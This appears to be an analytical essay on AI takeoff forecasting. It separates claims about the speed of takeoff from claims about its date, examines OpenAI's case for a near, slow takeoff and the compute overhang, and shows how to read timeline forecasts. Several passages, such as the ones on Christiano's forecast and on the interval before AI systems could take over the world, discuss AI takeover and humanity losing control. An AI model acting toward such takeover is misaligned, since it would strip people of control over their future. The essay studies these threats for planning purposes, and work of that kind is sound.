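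Automation therefore rises gradually over nearly seven years, yet is almost complete by 2032. However, Kwa warns that the model forecasts dates, not the takeoff that follows. It leaves out the wider economy and separate improvements in AI's research taste, which could make the step to superintelligence much faster. Still, if the first one-year doubling of world output came after 2034, a four-year doubling could begin as late as 2030 and still finish before it.

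The date is less certain than the formulas suggest. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and calls most of the parameter values educated guesses. Testing the model on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little AI R&D before 2025. But the date is fairly robust within the model. For 99% automation to come after 2036, the difficulty of improving software would have to grow at close to the fastest rate Kwa considered, and automation would have to increase slowly with effective compute. Either change would also make automation rise more gradually over time, so even among these near dates, slower paths tend to reach 99% automation later.

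## How speed and date are confused, and how to state a claim clearly

Kwa's model predicts that AI R&D automation will rise gradually and be almost complete by 2032. Someone who hears only the word "gradually" could easily think Kwa expects near-complete automation to be decades away. Several popular arguments about AI contain the same mistake, treating a claim about speed as a claim about date or the reverse.

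### From speed to date and back

One such argument is that there is plenty of time because takeoff will be slow. A slow takeoff does give people more time with AI that is strong but not yet overwhelming. But that time comes after takeoff begins, which could be next year.

A slow takeoff could also be quite short. Suppose world output doubles over four years starting in January 2027, then doubles again in a single year. The takeoff counts as slow under the four-year clause of the economic test, yet the one-year doubling is over by January 2032. If the point of no return comes before then, people have even less time to act.

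In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports hearing another argument, that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise it would already be adding noticeably to world output. This relies on an assumption about how takeoff will go, namely that AI's effect on growth will be visible for five years before it becomes enormous.

The assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose the rest of the economy grows 3% a year, while AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and its contribution triples every year after that. Growth is 3.9% in the third year, which looks like an ordinary good year. It reaches 11% in the fifth year and 27% in the sixth.

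Normal growth is still some evidence against a near date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within five years. The forecaster thinks growth would have a 60% chance of looking normal today if transformative AI were that close, and would certainly look normal if it were further away. Seeing normal growth should then lower the 40% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.60), or about 29%. It would fall to zero only if growth could never look normal so close to transformative AI.

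Kokotajlo also heard a version of this argument with specific dates. People told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to the world economy growing 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%. Anyone who had accepted the rule would then have had to consider transformative AI by 2032 very unlikely, regardless of what was happening in AI labs.

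People also infer a fast takeoff from a near date. A commenter on *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years, then carrying on where they left off. If takeoff had not yet started, it would arrive 20 years later and last just as long. The commenter also imagined a century of technological and economic progress happening overnight, which would produce extremely powerful AI by morning, after a takeoff of one day. Some causes therefore change only the date of takeoff, while others also change its duration. A near date implies a fast takeoff only if whatever brings the date closer also shortens the takeoff.

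Many people expect AGI soon but its effects much later. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued about whether AGI was over a century away or might be only 20 years off. Now even people who doubt that AI threatens human survival often expect AGI within ten years, or five. She suspects many of them think AGI will take far longer to transform the physical world. Some expect it to sustain 2% annual growth in the leading economies for a little longer, or to raise that growth by half a percentage point.

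Cotra thinks they are badly wrong about what AGI would do. But they aren't contradicting themselves, and part of the disagreement may come from their milder definition of AGI.

A weaker version of the argument does hold. Kokotajlo pointed out that a near date may leave too little time for the four-year doubling that the economic test requires. But that doesn't settle how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will take.

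### The complaint about "slow"

In the 2024 LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon asked people to stop using “slow takeoff”. Raemon had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took longer to arrive. Christiano, who had popularised the term, happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later, which made the two ideas hard to tell apart.

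Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff, also called a "slow" one, to arrive sooner on average, because AI would start helping with AI development earlier. Raemon thought people on the forum had already wasted a lot of time because of the word "slow", and worried that policymakers who were just starting to follow AI would mistake smooth progress for distant progress.

Other readers thought "fast" was the right word, since it describes the slope of a curve. A car that leaves Los Angeles on Monday may reach New York before a plane that leaves on Saturday, but the plane is still faster. And if the traveller is carrying an ice-cream cake, the length of the journey matters more than the arrival time.

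This is a good defence of the word, but it does little to justify using it in public, where people usually ask about AI because they want to know how soon it will come. If a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, and you answer that the slowest flight arrives at two and the fastest at five, the friend will be confused. The reader who had defended "fast" accepted this argument and came to think the terminology was bad.

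### What the replacements leave unclear

Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "hard" and "soft", which people may be less likely to mishear as "short". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work, but Raemon doubted that anyone would keep using such long words. Another reader suggested naming the unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff".

| Terms | What they describe | What they leave unclear |
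|---|---|---|
| Smooth and sharp | Whether progress jumps | How long takeoff lasts, since a smooth one could take six months |
| Gradual and sudden | Whether strong intermediate systems come first | How long those systems are around, though "gradual" sounds long |
| Hard and soft | The contrast in the older debate | Whether "hard" means brief, abrupt or confined to one project |
| Days-long, months-long, years-long | Duration | Which milestones the time runs between, and how progress is spread over it |

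None of these terms gives a date. One reader proposed describing speed and date separately, by calling a takeoff rapid or gradual and its onset soon or late.

Opposites like "slow" and "fast" also convey very little information. One person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, another if it lasts more than six months. Giving the length in months or years solves that problem, but only if both people measure between the same start and end points.

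One participant in the discussion therefore preferred to name two milestones and give the time between them. The interval this participant cared about most runs from when senior government officials realize that AGI and superintelligence may be coming to when a group of AI systems is able to take over the world. Governments are most likely to take drastic action in that interval, so its length matters for planning. But the length depends on who is in office and how well institutions could fight back, as well as on AI, and both milestones are vague.

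Changing the words seems worth the small effort because it removes one predictable misreading, though it won't help people who haven't settled which events they are talking about.

### Why OpenAI preferred near and slow

In OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman wrote that many at the company thought a near date with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of date and speed. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* gives the reasons. A slower takeoff would leave more time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment. A near date seemed to make coordination easier. It also seemed likely to slow takeoff because there would be less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could quickly use for more powerful AI once they learned how.

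Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to make the strongest case for this view, though neither fully accepted it. They grant that a far, slow takeoff looks better in the abstract, because people get just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. OpenAI's preference makes sense only if a near takeoff is more likely to be slow than a far one.

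They give two main reasons for thinking so. Only a few laboratories, all Western, led the field in 2023, and most took the risks seriously, so they might have found it easier to slow down together than a larger, more varied group would later. The compute overhang might also have been small compared with what it would become.

Hadshar and Lintz add that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then test safety methods on very powerful systems, and governments tend to regulate technologies that people already use. One commenter guessed that it was worth ten times as much for alignment research, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

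The argument can be put into numbers. Let near mean two years of preparation and far mean twenty, and let a slow takeoff last five years and a fast one six months. If a year during takeoff is worth ten years before it, the four combinations come out like this:

| | Years before takeoff | Years during takeoff | Total value, in years before takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and slow | 2 | 5 | 52 |
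| Near and fast | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Far and slow | 20 | 5 | 70 |
| Far and fast | 20 | 0.5 | 25 |

Near and slow easily beats far and fast, but nobody gets to pick a box. Suppose the chance of a slow takeoff is p if takeoff is near and q if it is far, and a year during takeoff is worth k years before it. With these durations, near is better on average only if

k(p − q) > 4.

When k is 10, a near date is better only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 40 percentage points. If it raises the chance from 50% to 70%, the far date is still better. The exact threshold depends on the invented durations, but OpenAI's reasoning holds only if a near date makes a slow takeoff much more likely, and Hadshar and Lintz offer only plausible reasons to think it does.

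A commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, but they can choose to develop AI faster. The commenter thought this could still be worthwhile and imagined two worlds to show why. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and going faster lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and going faster raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, going faster raises the average chance from 3% to 25%. That gain depends on the 50% guess, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

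Some readers doubted that the reasoning had guided OpenAI's decisions. One suspected that Altman was justifying what he wanted to do anyway, and thought releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI nearer and made coordination harder.

The criticism grew in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would increase the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to keep small.

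Readers of the forum version of the essay disagreed about what "slow" meant. One accused Lovely of misunderstanding the term, because a fast takeoff "occurs later in time than a slow takeoff". If so, building chips sooner would make takeoff slower. Another reader replied that a later start makes takeoff faster only if the end date is fixed. Extra chips could bring the end nearer without moving the start, making takeoff both sooner and shorter.

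The second reader was right about what OpenAI wrote. The statement refers to the speed "from the initial AGI to more powerful successor systems", which is a duration. Hadshar and Lintz add that the takeoff should be continuous, because they think Altman probably meant this too.

A better defence of building chips is that putting them straight into AI systems avoids an overhang, which grows when computing gets cheaper and nobody uses it for AI. If investors had ignored AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two and a half, computing that costs $7 trillion today would cost $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly put an enormous amount of it to use. Developers who use chips right away also learn from each new system as they build it. But they can move busy chips from serving customers to running a better AI, so a large supply could still shorten takeoff. Lovely later pointed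 out that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

### How to read a forecast

Four questions bring out what a claim about takeoff or timelines contains:

1. At which milestone does the clock start? For a timeline it starts today, and for a takeoff it starts at something like human-level AI.
2. At which milestone does it stop?
3. What is the forecaster measuring: AI's abilities, the pace of research, world output or who is in control?
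4. What is the date, how likely is it and what does it assume?

Much of the confusion comes from people meaning different end milestones. Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use "timelines" to mean the time until AI takes over AI R&D, until it changes the physical world, until the point of no return, until machines are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. In November, Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

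A claim Sam Altman made in 2026 is unclear about both the speed and the date of takeoff. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", with AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". He may have meant that takeoff would start sooner, take less time, or both. Comparing this with his original view doesn't help much, since in 2023 he said that takeoff could be slow or fast.

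Christiano's November forecast of a high risk of AI takeover within three years is much clearer about what would have to happen in that time. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He says no quantitative model can supply the probability, so "high" is his own judgement.

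The forecast leaves out the speed of takeoff. Takeover within three years could follow two years of rapidly improving superhuman AI, or a few weeks of it. His separate estimate of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year has a different end point, because a superintelligence could exist for some time without taking over. Zvi also lists among Christiano's points that AI could make ten years of progress in one year, which, like Cotra's measure, is a rate rather than a duration.

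The AI Futures Project's November update states its forecast more completely. Lifland and colleagues tie their 2027 date to a defined milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, and assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

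The update's title refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027, which could mean that the explosion starts that year or that it both starts and finishes then. The headline forecasts don't show which is meant, because they stop at top-expert-dominating AI and give no date for superintelligence. No superhuman AI researcher existed when the group published the update on November 10, so if top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, the step from one to the other will take less than 14 months. The chance of a step that short is therefore at least as high as the group's 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

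Checking the milestones also prevents mistakes when comparing the group's forecasts over the year:

| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | About 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | 2027 |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's April and November dates differ by about a year, but his view changed by more than that, because the November date is for a more advanced system, which can do all of a developer's AI research as well as its programming.

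Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In the same post, Zvi counts even this narrow system as a kind of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project reserves that word for a much later milestone, so the two sets of dates for "superintelligence" refer to different events.

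Subtracting the median date for human-level AI from the median date for superintelligence doesn't necessarily give the median length of takeoff. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios. Human-level AI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2034 in the first, 2029 and 2030 in the second, and 2035 and 2036 in the third. The median dates are 2029 and 2034, five years apart. But takeoff lasts seven years in the first scenario and one year in each of the others, so its median length is one year.

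Of the year's claims, one from February comes closest to being complete. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was going at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that continued, they wrote, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the claim gives both milestones and both dates, readers can work out that the takeoff would last about a year and a half. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the takeoff would then run from about August 2027 to December 2028, making it both sooner and two months shorter.

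Even this claim includes no probability. It describes what would happen if the pace continued, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as growth in computing power and staff slowed, not counting any help from AI.

Altman could have made his remark checkable. With invented figures, it might read: "If nobody deliberately slows down, there is a 50% chance that AI will do all of our research by the end of 2028. Once it does, there is a 60% chance of superintelligence within a year, up from the 30% I would have given in 2023."
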